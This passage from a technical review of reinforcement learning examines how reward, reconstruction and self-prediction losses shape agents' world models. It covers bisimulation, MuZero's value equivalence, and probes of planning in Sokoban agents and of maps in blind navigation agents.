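This guarantee is weak in practice. With $\gamma = c = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 8, while no value in the textbook maze exceeds 1.

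The experiments are more persuasive. On plain control tasks, an agent with a reconstruction loss generally did best. With natural videos in the background, DBC did substantially better than agents with reconstruction or contrastive losses. In a realistic highway simulator, DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent trained on reward alone and 107 for DeepMDP, which learns a latent transition model, but DBC crashed harder than DeepMDP. The reward-only agent also did better than the agents with reconstruction and contrastive losses. The simulator rewarded progress along the road at every step, so this result is only weak evidence about sparse rewards.

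Features learned from one reward may be useless for another. Zhang and colleagues found that an encoder trained on walking also worked for standing and running, but they would not expect it to work for picking up objects, which have no effect on a walking reward. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) makes the same criticism and recommends bisimulation only when the task is known in advance. It also notes that DBC's transition model can make the encoder keep irrelevant noise if the noise is correlated over time.

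### When every reward is zero

Before the first reward, $|r_i - r_j|$ is zero for every pair, so the target is just $\gamma$ times the distance between predicted next states. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two latent states. If the transition model's predictions stay within the same range and $\gamma = 0.95$, no target exceeds $0.95D$. Each full round of training towards these targets therefore shrinks the largest distance by at least 5%, and after 100 rounds less than 1% remains. The only solution is to map every image to the same latent state. The stop-gradient that helps self-prediction avoid collapse doesn't help here, because the bisimulation loss directly pulls latent states together.

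The first success initially changes little. If one step out of 1,700 earned a reward, only about one in 850 random pairs of steps has different rewards. That difference can affect the other pairs only through the transition model, which spreads it back from the goal one step at a time.

This happens in experiments too. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) found that DBC struggled on a task with sparse rewards. With distractions added, DBC made no progress, although a reward-only agent eventually started to learn. The paper's proposed fix includes intrinsic rewards, which the agent generates for itself. In another sparse task with distractions, every method without intrinsic rewards scored near zero throughout.

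*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the real rewards in the metric with a network's predictions of them. It proves that distances then stay above zero, as long as the predictions contain some random error. This prevents collapse, but distances that come from prediction errors may not reflect the layout of a maze.

### Splitting the picture into two parts

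Fu and colleagues think reconstruction captures too much information and reward prediction too little. For example, the position of a humanoid's centre of mass may be enough to predict the reward for moving forward, but choosing the next movement may require its whole pose. Their method, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), therefore keeps both losses and uses two world models.

The task model learns to predict reward. The distractor model learns features from which a separate network cannot predict reward. Each model draws a picture, and a learned mask $M$ combines the two:

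$$\hat x = M \odot \hat x_{\text{task}} + (1-M)\odot \hat x_{\text{distractor}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The combined picture has to match the real one, so the task model can leave out anything the distractor model draws. The policy uses only the task model. To stop the distractor model from doing nothing, Fu and colleagues also train it to reconstruct the whole picture by itself.

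With video backgrounds, TIA beat Dreamer and DBC on running and standing tasks, and its task model reconstructed the robot's body without the video. When the agent had to push a block to a goal among similar-looking blocks, TIA's lead over Dreamer grew with the number of distractors. TIA also clearly beat DreamerV2 on a set of six Atari games that Fu and colleagues had chosen because model-based agents did badly on them. In Demon Attack, Robotank and Yars Revenge, it matched or beat DQN and Rainbow after half as many steps. The Atari games have irrelevant detail of their own, so the benefit isn't limited to backgrounds that researchers added.

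TIA needs informative rewards to separate task-relevant features from distractors. When rewards are sparse early in training, almost no feature helps predict them, not even the robot's position. The distractor model can then capture the whole image, leaving nothing for the task model to represent. Fu and colleagues suggest adjusting the loss weights during training to avoid this, but they expect TIA to do worse when rewards are very sparse.

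Denoised MDPs, a method from 2022, divides information more finely, into four types, based on whether the agent can control it and whether it affects reward. The method keeps only information that meets both conditions. A bonus that depends on the weather, for instance, affects reward, but the agent can't control it. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), the method separated relevant from irrelevant parts, but its performance with distractions was moderate and varied a lot between runs.

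### Remedies that rely less on reward

DreamerPro replaces image reconstruction with predicting how closely each image matches a set of learned reference vectors, called prototypes, so the world model doesn't have to reproduce the background's pixels. A slowly changing copy of the encoder determines the matches, and the world model has to predict them both from its latent state and from a slightly shifted copy of the image. An algorithm spreads the images evenly over the prototypes to guard against collapse.

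On the five tasks that Deng and colleagues tested both with and without distracting video, adding the video lowered Dreamer's average score from 765 to 49 and DreamerPro's from 865 to 541. DreamerPro's robustness may come partly from reward, because the researchers also multiplied the weight of the reward-prediction loss by up to a thousand for the video tests. Dreamer had the same weight of 1,000 but still failed when its encoder also had to reconstruct the video. This partly answers the objection that reward gradients seemed useless in DreamerV2 only because the image loss was so much larger.

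MuDreamer learns to predict rewards, values and the agent's own previous action, and no reconstruction gradient reaches its world model. It is a mixed case. The value targets come from reward, but the action loss doesn't need any. To work out which action the agent just took, the encoder has to notice what the action changed, and a passing car is no help. Burchi and Timofte compared it with DreamerPro, DreamerV3 and TPC, a version of Dreamer with a contrastive loss. All scores are with video backgrounds:

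| Agent | Mean of 20 tasks | Cartpole Balance Sparse | Cartpole Swingup Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuDreamer | 517.0 | 898.7 | 0.0 |
| DreamerPro | 445.2 | 198.4 | 17.8 |
| TPC | 372.8 | 26.9 | 0.2 |
| DreamerV3 | 83.6 | 18.4 | 0.3 |
| Random actions | 47.9 | 53.9 | 0.0 |

Both Cartpole tasks give a reward only while a pole is upright. In the balancing task, the pole starts upright, so even random actions earn some reward, and MuDreamer did well. In the swing-up task, the pole starts hanging down and random actions earn nothing. All four agents scored close to zero on it. Exploration can't be the whole problem, because DreamerV3 scored 793 and MuDreamer 582 on the same task with a plain background.

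MuDreamer's average score on plain backgrounds fell from 785 to 629 without the value loss, to 648 without the action loss, and to 505 without either. Burchi and Timofte didn't repeat these tests with video backgrounds, so it is unclear which loss made the agent robust to them. They say that action prediction is particularly useful when rewards are extremely sparse, but in Hauri and Zenke's Crafter tests, MuDreamer scored half as much as Dreamer.

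### Accurate predictions and poor plans

An encoder that ignores the background can still keep the wrong information. Three studies from 2026 examined this problem in world models used to plan towards an image of a goal, without any reward. The planner tries many action sequences in the model and picks the one whose final latent state is closest to that of the goal image.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split the prediction error into two parts. From one starting point, let $z_j$ be the true latent state after action sequence $j$ and $p_j$ the predicted one, with averages $\bar z$ and $\bar p$ over $K$ sequences. Then

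$$\frac1K\sum_j\lVert p_j-z_j\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar p-\bar z\rVert^2 + \frac1K\sum_j\big\lVert(p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\big\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error that all the predictions share, and the second is the error in the predicted differences between actions. Suppose two moves lead to positions 10 and 12, and the goal is at 20. A model that predicts 14 and 16 has a squared error of 16, but the planner still picks the right move. A model that predicts 11 for both has a squared error of 1, but the planner can't tell which move is better. The shared error can also matter. If the goal were at 13, the first model would lead the planner to the wrong move.

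Min and colleagues tested four world models on four tasks. The error shared across actions was the larger part of the prediction error in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those, correcting only the differences between actions led to better choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. In a separate experiment with another model, LeWorldModel, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. In the most extreme case, a version of LeWorldModel without its protection against collapse, prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but the model succeeded less often on every task.

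Distances between latent states can mislead a planner too. Two squares on either side of a wall may look almost the same but be many moves apart. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss called RC-aux, which trains LeWorldModel to predict several steps ahead and to estimate whether one state can be reached from another within a given number of steps. The labels come from recorded episodes. If the agent took 12 steps to get from one state to another, the label is "yes" for a limit of 15 and "no" for a limit of 10, though the "no" may be wrong because a shorter route might exist. On a task with a wall in the way, the success rate rose from 52.8% to 83.6%. The added training used the same kind of experience and no reward.

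Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, instead added a loss that trains the latent state to encode the positions that determine success. In a block-stacking task, a robot's hand had to end up within 2 cm of its goal position, but without this loss, a linear probe on LeWorldModel's latent states was typically off by 3.2 cm. Training on both the hand and block positions raised the success rate from 30.1% to about 35%. Success rates on two other tasks rose by about 3.5 points.

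More accurate position information did not always improve performance. Training on the hand's position cut the probe's error to 0.14 cm, but training on the hand alone didn't improve stacking. With a different, frozen encoder, training on the block alone lowered success by 7.7 points. Hara and Suzuki mostly trained one model per condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Their loss is also far more informative than a sparse reward, because it gives the correct positions for every frame.

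### Whether reward has to build the model

None of the successful remedies built the world model from reward alone. TIA's task model still learns from reconstruction, DBC's transition model from self-prediction, and MuDreamer's encoder partly from actions. Reward mainly influences which details the model keeps. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) separates these two roles explicitly. It takes the latent state of a predictive world model and trains a second encoder, with a bisimulation objective, to remove irrelevant visual features from it.

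Choosing among existing features also takes much less information than building a world model. If a predictive loss has already produced 50 useful features, identifying the ones that matter takes at most 50 bits, one yes-or-no answer for each, while a full map of the textbook maze takes up to 1,040 bits. A few successes could therefore supply much of the information needed, as long as the predictive loss has produced the right features.

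In the video tests, an encoder with too little capacity has to drop some detail, and before the first reward it has no reward signal to guide what it drops. A larger model may help, as the cheetah experiment suggests, and so may a criterion that doesn't need reward. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* favours features relevant to what the agent can control, and RC-aux uses how many steps apart two states are. Neither criterion is the same as relevance to the task. Fu and colleagues point out that when a robot arm pushes an object, a loss based on control can easily capture the arm and miss the object.

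The reward-only agents in the driving simulator and the Distracting Control Suite show that reward can also train an encoder directly from cluttered images, at least when it arrives often. When reward is sparse, the evidence suggests that predictive losses supply most of the model and reward later selects from it. The agent must still succeed sometimes for reward to play this smaller role, and none of the four agents on the swing-up task succeeded often enough with a video in the background.

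## World models trained only on reward, value and policy targets

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari, is the best evidence that an agent can learn a world model without a predictive loss. It learns a transition function and plans with it, but no term in its loss compares the model's predictions with later pictures or latent states. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games, although AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero had to learn them. Later tests showed that such a model is accurate mainly for moves the agent already tends to make.

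### How MuZero trains its model

An encoder $h$ turns recent observations into a latent state. A transition function $g$ takes a latent state and a move, and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward. A third network, $f$, reads move probabilities $p$ and a value $v$ from any latent state:

$$z^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (\hat r^k, z^k) = g(z^{k-1}, a_{t+k}), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(z^k)$$

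This makes $g$ an explicit world model. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), a theoretical study of MuZero-style methods, calls the learning of the dynamics implicit because the dynamics are trained only through predictions of other quantities at later steps.

For each training example, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, encodes its start, and runs $g$ forward for $K = 5$ steps using the moves the agent actually made. The loss is

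$$L_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell_r(r_{t+k}, \hat r^k) + \ell_v(G_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell_p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The reward target $r_{t+k}$ is the reward the agent received. The value target $G_{t+k}$ is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the sum of the next few rewards plus a value estimate for the state after them. The policy target $\pi_{t+k}$ comes from a search, and the last term keeps the weights small. Gradients pass back through all five steps, so an error in the value predicted at step 5 changes both $g$ and $h$. No term in the loss specifies what a latent state should represent. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

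The search, which the designers programmed, simulates possible futures inside the model, 50 per move in Atari and 800 in board games. At each latent state in a simulation, it picks the move with the highest

$$Q(z,a) + c\; p(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average return found so far, $N$ counts visits, and this $c$ is about 1.25. The share of visits that each first move gets becomes the policy target.

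In Go, the reward is a single number at the end of the game, but the search produces a policy target for every turn. Even with only four possible moves, there are 23,426 ways to divide 50 visits among them, so one target could carry up to 14.5 bits. The search computes most of this information from what the networks have already learned. The new information about the environment comes from the real observation at step $t+k$, where the search for $\pi_{t+k}$ starts. To predict the result of that search from five moves earlier, the transition function has to keep track of whatever in the real position affects it. Observations therefore influence MuZero's training through the targets, much as they do in temporal-difference learning.

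Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much the search-based targets matter by training a similar network on the Atari game Ms. Pacman using Q-learning without search. It learned more slowly than the version with search and ended with a much lower score. They suspect that search gives a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's targets, which are biased and noisy.

### What the results in Go and Atari show

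MuZero's model still worked well in Go when the search ran for 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. Search with this learned model did as well as AlphaZero's search with a perfect simulator. All of MuZero's losses depend on reward, directly or through values and search, so its gradients are reward gradients in the sense used here. Reward gradients are evidently enough to train a model for planning, even when the reward comes only at the end of a game.

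Go is still an easier case than the maze because every finished game gives a nonzero reward, as it did for AlphaZero. MuZero also gets a list of the legal moves in the real position, but not in the simulated positions it searches.

On 57 Atari games, MuZero reached a median of about 20 times the human score after 20 billion frames, and beat the best earlier agent in 42 games. These scores are weaker evidence of an accurate model, because searching more than about 100 futures per move brought no further gain, and MuZero played well even when it chose moves from its policy network with almost no search. By the end of training, the policy had apparently learned most of what the search could add.

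### Models that are right only about values

MuZero's approach makes sense if a model only has to be right about things that affect decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a communication network that uses drones. A model that predicts where the users will be but not when their connections will lag is useless for running the network.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that gives each state a number, the Bellman operator computes the expected reward plus the discounted $v$ of the next state:

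$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi,\;s'}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

A model has its own version, $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$, which uses the model's rewards and transitions. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v = \mathcal T_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal V$$

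Take the four-square corridor again, with a reward of 1 for moving right out of square 4 and $\gamma = 0.95$. Let $\Pi$ contain only the policy "always move right", and let $\mathcal V$ contain only its values, which are 0.857, 0.903, 0.95 and 1 for squares 1 to 4. In reality, moving right from square 2 leads to square 3. Suppose a model instead predicts a jump to square 4 with a probability of 65% and a step back to square 1 with a probability of 35%. The expected value of the next square is then

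$$0.65 \times 1 + 0.35 \times 0.857 \approx 0.95$$

This equals the value of square 3 up to rounding, so the model gets every value in its set right, even though both moves it predicts are impossible. If a designer puts a key on square 3, the model predicts that an agent moving right from square 2 will never land there.

Adding functions to $\mathcal V$ rules out such models. The full transition table of the 47-square maze has 8,648 free probabilities. If $\Pi$ contains one policy for each of the four moves, Grimm and colleagues' upper bound on the number that remain free is $8{,}836 - 188k$, where $k$ is the number of independent functions in $\mathcal V$. The bound reaches zero at 47 functions, one for each square, leaving only the true table.

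These value functions don't have to come from reward. In one of Grimm and colleagues' experiments, a pole-balancing task, they were randomly generated neural networks. When model capacity was limited, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models that tried to fit all transitions. This supports being selective about what to model, but the training signal came from observed transitions. MuZero's value functions, by contrast, do come from reward.

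A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires only that a model give the right long-run value for each policy in $\Pi$. Many wrong models can meet this requirement even if $\Pi$ contains every possible policy, and planning perfectly in any of them still gives an optimal policy. In a small world of four connected rooms, one such model let the agent move diagonally, which the real environment did not allow. Its values were still right for every policy, but only for the reward used in that world. The theorem on competent agents would rule out such a model for an agent that has to reach any square on request.

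Grimm and colleagues also proved that, under a smoothness assumption, minimising a simplified version of MuZero's loss makes the model's values correct for one policy, the agent's current one. Their guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies, and the textbook maze has about $2 \times 10^{28}$ of them. When they also trained MuZero on the values of some of its past policies, its median Atari score rose slightly.

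Randomness causes another problem. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that if a model samples its next state at random, comparing the values of single samples adds an unwanted term to the loss:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{value-equivalence error} + \mathrm{Var}\big(V(\hat z)\big)$$

Training then favours models with too little randomness, even over the correct one. MuZero avoids this problem because its transition function is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under continuity assumptions, a deterministic model can still give the correct expected value one step ahead in a random environment. For the icy square, it could predict an invented latent state whose value lies between those of the two real outcomes.

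### Testing the model on unfamiliar moves

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent in practice. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, two small control tasks, and 20 on Breakout. For a given series of $h$ moves, they compared the rewards the model predicted with those the environment would really give:

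$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\Big|$$

When the agent's own policy chose the moves, the error was close to zero for short sequences but grew steadily with length, even within the number of steps the model was trained to predict (10 in the control tasks and 5 in Breakout). So the model wasn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

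He and colleagues then ranked every possible series of 8 moves in Cart Pole, and of 4 moves in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to make them. The model's error was larger for less likely series. They also saved each agent at several points in training and used its model from one point to evaluate its policy from another. In the control tasks, early models gave very inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because an agent can't find a better policy by searching a model that evaluates it inaccurately. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five moves are too few for policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

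To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues replaced the policy network's move probabilities in the search with equal ones, and the value network with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but far less well than the same search with a perfect simulator. When they restored the policy network's probabilities, planning improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though still much less than with the perfect simulator. In Breakout, planning never beat the policy network alone.

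The search formula explains why this weakness rarely shows in normal play. Suppose two moves have the same estimated value, but the policy network gives one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. Without added exploration noise, the search tries the unlikely move only after about 98 visits to the likely one, and in Atari it stops after 50. It therefore mostly visits familiar moves, where the model is most accurate. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that simulations guided by the policy network had smaller value errors than unguided ones.

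The long searches in Go don't contradict these findings, because the policy network guided them too. He et al. speculate that MuZero succeeds more because its model helps the network represent values and policies than because the model can be used to find new policies. They caution that their results may not apply to agents trained with additional losses.

### Adding self-prediction to MuZero

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents EfficientZero, which is MuZero with an added predictive loss, called a consistency loss, and two other changes. Ye and colleagues argue that with little data, none of MuZero's losses provides enough signal to learn a model. Rewards are single numbers and often sparse, early value estimates are noisy, and the policy targets depend on a search that needs a good model. The consistency loss is nearly the same as SPR's self-prediction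 loss, but EfficientZero also uses the resulting model to plan.

The test was again Atari 100k, which gives an agent one 50,000th of the frames in MuZero's main Atari run. A score of 1 is human level:

| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.227 | 0.562 |
| EfficientZero | 1.090 | 1.943 |
| EfficientZero without the consistency loss | 0.340 | 0.881 |
| EfficientZero predicting each reward separately | 0.552 | 1.482 |
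| EfficientZero without corrected value targets | 0.836 | 1.47 |

Removing the consistency loss reduced performance the most, cutting the median by more than two thirds. Since the rewards and the search stayed the same, this is strong evidence for the predictive-construction claim when data is scarce. MuZero's results after 20 billion frames show that, with enough experience, reward-based targets can make up for the missing loss.

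Ye and colleagues also froze the trained networks and used a decoder to reconstruct frames from their latent states. Without the consistency loss, the decoder could reconstruct the current frame but not the frames the model predicted, whereas with the loss it could reconstruct the basic content of both. The predicted states may still contain the missing detail in a form the decoder can't use, because without the loss $g$ isn't trained to represent a situation in the same way as the encoder.

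### New levels and new tasks

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, asked whether predictive losses help MuZero in situations it has not met before. They used ProcGen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. Each agent trained on 500 levels of a game for 30 million frames, then played unseen levels. On this scale, 1 is the highest possible score:

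| Agent | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, no model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a value-equivalent model, no planning | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.64 |

Learning a value-equivalent model improved the Q-learning agent even though the agent never planned with it, which fits He and colleagues' view of the model's purpose. Adding a predictive loss to MuZero improved performance as much as moving from Q-learning to MuZero. Predictive losses barely helped with only 10 training levels, but they helped a lot with 100 or more.

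Anand and colleagues trained a separate decoder on MuZero's latent states in the game Chaser, using a stop-gradient so that the decoder's training didn't change MuZero. MuZero's latent states held precise information about the character's position only for the current moment. When a reconstruction loss was added to MuZero's training, the model could also predict the position several steps ahead. The character's position clearly matters for the reward, so ordinary MuZero was missing information that a value-equivalent model would be expected to need. Anand and colleagues suggest that even the task-relevant dynamics may be hard to learn from reward alone in complicated environments.

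Predictive losses did not help on Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm has to perform new tasks. After training on 10 tasks, MuZero succeeded at unseen ones 26.5% of the time without reconstruction and 25.0% with it, while Q-learning succeeded 6.8% of the time. After 45 training tasks, the rates were 17.7%, 18.5% and 10.8%. Reconstruction also didn't speed up learning when the agents practised the new tasks, though agents trained with it finished with success rates a few points higher.

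Anand and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The agents' data came from pursuing the old tasks, and gradients from those tasks may have made the model overemphasise features relevant to them. Even an agent with a perfect model would have to find out what the new task rewards. Meta-World is therefore a poor test of whether the predictive loss improved the model, but it shows that a better model does not necessarily improve performance on a new task.

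None of these comparisons isolates the period before the first reward. In the textbook maze, MuZero's reward and value targets would all be zero during that period, and the search would mostly return the policy network's probabilities. A collapsed model would fit these targets almost perfectly. Voelcker and colleagues note that self-prediction helps with sparse rewards because it lets a model learn meaningful transitions before its value estimates are accurate. In their experiments with simulated humanoids, agents trained with value-based model losses needed self-prediction to make any progress.

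But even with self-prediction, the agent still has to find the reward. In Private Eye, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, EfficientZero scored 97 after two hours of play, compared with 25 for random play and 69,571 for the human reference.

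## What is found inside agents trained on reward alone

MuZero has a separate transition function and a search procedure, so researchers can test its model directly. Most reward-trained agents have neither, so researchers have to search their features for anything they have learned about how their environment works. Such searches have found plans in agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, and maps in the memory of agents that navigate buildings blind. These agents were trained without a predictive loss, so the plans and maps must have come from training on reward. But the agents' rewards were much denser than the single +1 in the textbook maze.

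### Probes and interventions

A linear probe takes a vector of activations $g$ from a trained network and computes a score for each possible answer $k$:

$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

The probe's prediction is the class with the highest score. Training the probe changes only the vectors $w_k$, not the network. If the probe is accurate on new data, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

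The probe might still have computed the answer itself, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on the raw observations or on an untrained network's activations. But even a probe that outperforms these shows only that the information is present in the agent's activations. For example, a navigation agent's features might record the colour of the floor even though nothing later in the network depends on it.

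An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The simplest version adds one of the probe's own vectors to the activations:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

This makes the probe more likely to answer $k$. If the network relies on the same information as the probe, the agent should behave as if $k$ were true. Any large disturbance can change an agent's behavior, so researchers also try random vectors of similar length.

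### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced an agent for such puzzles called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It has no separate world model or built-in search, but it behaves as if it plans. For example, it solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps before its first move.

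The main version has three recurrent layers. Each layer's memory is a grid with one cell per board square, and each cell holds 32 numbers per channel set. A cell's update depends mainly on that cell and its eight neighbours. The whole stack runs three times before every move, and each run is called a "tick".

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC agent and probed it for the direction from which it would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe took only the 32 numbers in that square's cell as input, so it had just 160 weights.

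In the second layer, the box probe's F1 score, averaged over the five answers, was about 0.93 out of 1. A baseline probe given only the contents of the square scored 0.25. When both probes were also given the eight neighbouring squares, they scored 0.95 and 0.52. This baseline is weak because a linear probe can't compute a route across the board from nine squares, so the interventions are more important evidence.

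For these, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares of the short route, and a direction vector to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Success rates, in percent, depended on the layer:

| Layer | Agent's route | Same, random vectors | Box's route | Same, random vectors |
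|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The agent therefore uses these representations to choose its moves, at least on simple levels made for the experiment. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and intervened on hard levels from the standard collection. Changing a box's planned direction worked 49.3% of the time on average, or 82.5% when success in any of the three other directions counted. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7.1% of the time, although the probe for it was fairly accurate (F1 of 72%).

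Part of the gap comes from the method, because they changed only the current square and the rest of the network's plan still conflicted with the change. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, also blocked the short route at every step. The agent also resisted pushes that would get a box stuck against a wall. On hard levels, the plan for the boxes seems to matter most, and the agent's own path mostly follows from it.

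### How the plans grow

The agent's plans take several ticks of computation to form. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans matched its later behaviour better and better.

They also built levels where a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target permanently blocks the corridor. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels with no extra time, but with 14 squares it needed three thinking steps to solve that many. In the examples they show, the decoded path grows backwards from the end of the corridor. Once it reaches the entrance, the agent changes its plan and pushes the first box out of the way.

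The plans and the benefit from thinking time appeared together during training. Bush and colleagues saved the network every million steps for the first 50 million. Saved networks whose plans a probe could decode more accurately also solved more additional levels when given thinking time.

The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 even learned to give itself more time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Its plans improved faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing it to spend six steps thinking removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent had evidently learned from reward to give up a few points for a better plan.

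Bush and colleagues looked at decoded plans and thought the process looked like bidirectional search, which extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) confirmed much of this from the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

They found that single channels of the memory hold the plan, so no probe is needed to read it. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. Suppose a box is on the first square of a four-square corridor and a target is on the last. The encoder activates the "right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 3, where a push right would put the box on the target. One set of weights then spreads the activation forwards from square 1, another spreads it backwards from square 3, and the two activations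 meet at square 2. Other weights let a path turn a corner.

Walls produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along a path until the dead end disappears. If a box has two possible paths, their channels suppress each other at the square where the paths split, and only the stronger path stays active. Cutting the weights between two competing channels left both paths active.

The weights that extend a path encode the rule that a box pushed right moves one square right, and the negative values at walls mark impossible moves. Together these form part of a transition function, which the network uses to choose its moves. This is much more than a set of predictive features, though it is not a complete simulator.

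To check that these channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from earlier ticks. Erasing this information from the 59 channels that hold paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Writing to the channels directly also changed the agent's behaviour more reliably than using the earlier probes, which had put some weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan. Attempts to change the agent's own movements succeeded 53.2% of the time with direct writing, up from 20.7% with the probes.

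It is less clear how far the network evaluates its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it gave each plan a value, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search by comparing several plans. The later work found competing paths, but the winner is often just the one that connects to a target first. Activation spreads only a few squares per tick, so short paths have an advantage without the network having to calculate their length.

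### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, studied a very different network, whose memory is an ordinary LSTM with no grid that could line up with a floor plan. The agent has to reach a given point in a simulated copy of a real building. It has no camera or touch sensor. Its only inputs are the goal's location, its own position and heading relative to the start, and its last action.

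In buildings it had never visited, the agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time, mostly by following walls. Its paths had an efficiency score of 62.9%, where 100% would mean always taking the shortest path. A hand-written wall-following program scored 46%, even though it was told at each wall whether to turn left or right.

To test how much the agent relied on memory, Wijmans and colleagues limited it to its most recent observations. It almost never succeeded with only the latest one, and its performance improved until it had about 1,000, enough to cover 89 metres of walking. This may not be its exact memory span, because the agent wasn't trained with such a limit. But agents trained from the start with a limit of 256 steps also did worse than those with no limit.

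A linear probe on the agent's memory identified with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. A probe using only 10 of the 3,072 numbers in memory reached 96%.

For the floor plan, they trained a larger decoder to use the agent's memory to draw the free space within 2.5 metres of its path. The overlap between the drawn and real free space averaged 32.5% of the area covered by either, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network that had followed the same path. The maps are rough, and some of their detail came from what the decoder had learned about buildings in general, such as that corridors have two parallel walls.

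In another test, the researchers copied the agent's final memory into a second blind agent and sent that agent on the same trip. The second agent's efficiency score was 85%, 22 points higher than the first agent's. The copied memory accounts for an estimated 13 of those points, because second agents that started with an empty memory or one from an untrained network scored 13 points lower. The memory was equally useful for the trip back.

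The transplant shows that the first agent's memory contains a usable map, much as an accurate probe would. It was not quite an intervention on the first agent, because the second agent had learned from reward to use the memories it received. The evidence that the first agent used its memory comes from the test that removed older observations.

The maps leave out detail about detours. In a sample of 216 trips, 62% included at least one detour that looped back on itself, and these detours lasted about 100 steps on average. Decoders of the agent's past positions made larger errors for positions on such detours, and the second agent tended to skip them. A complete floor plan would include the detours, but they are of little use to an agent heading for a goal. This fits the idea that reward selects only for knowledge that affects reward.

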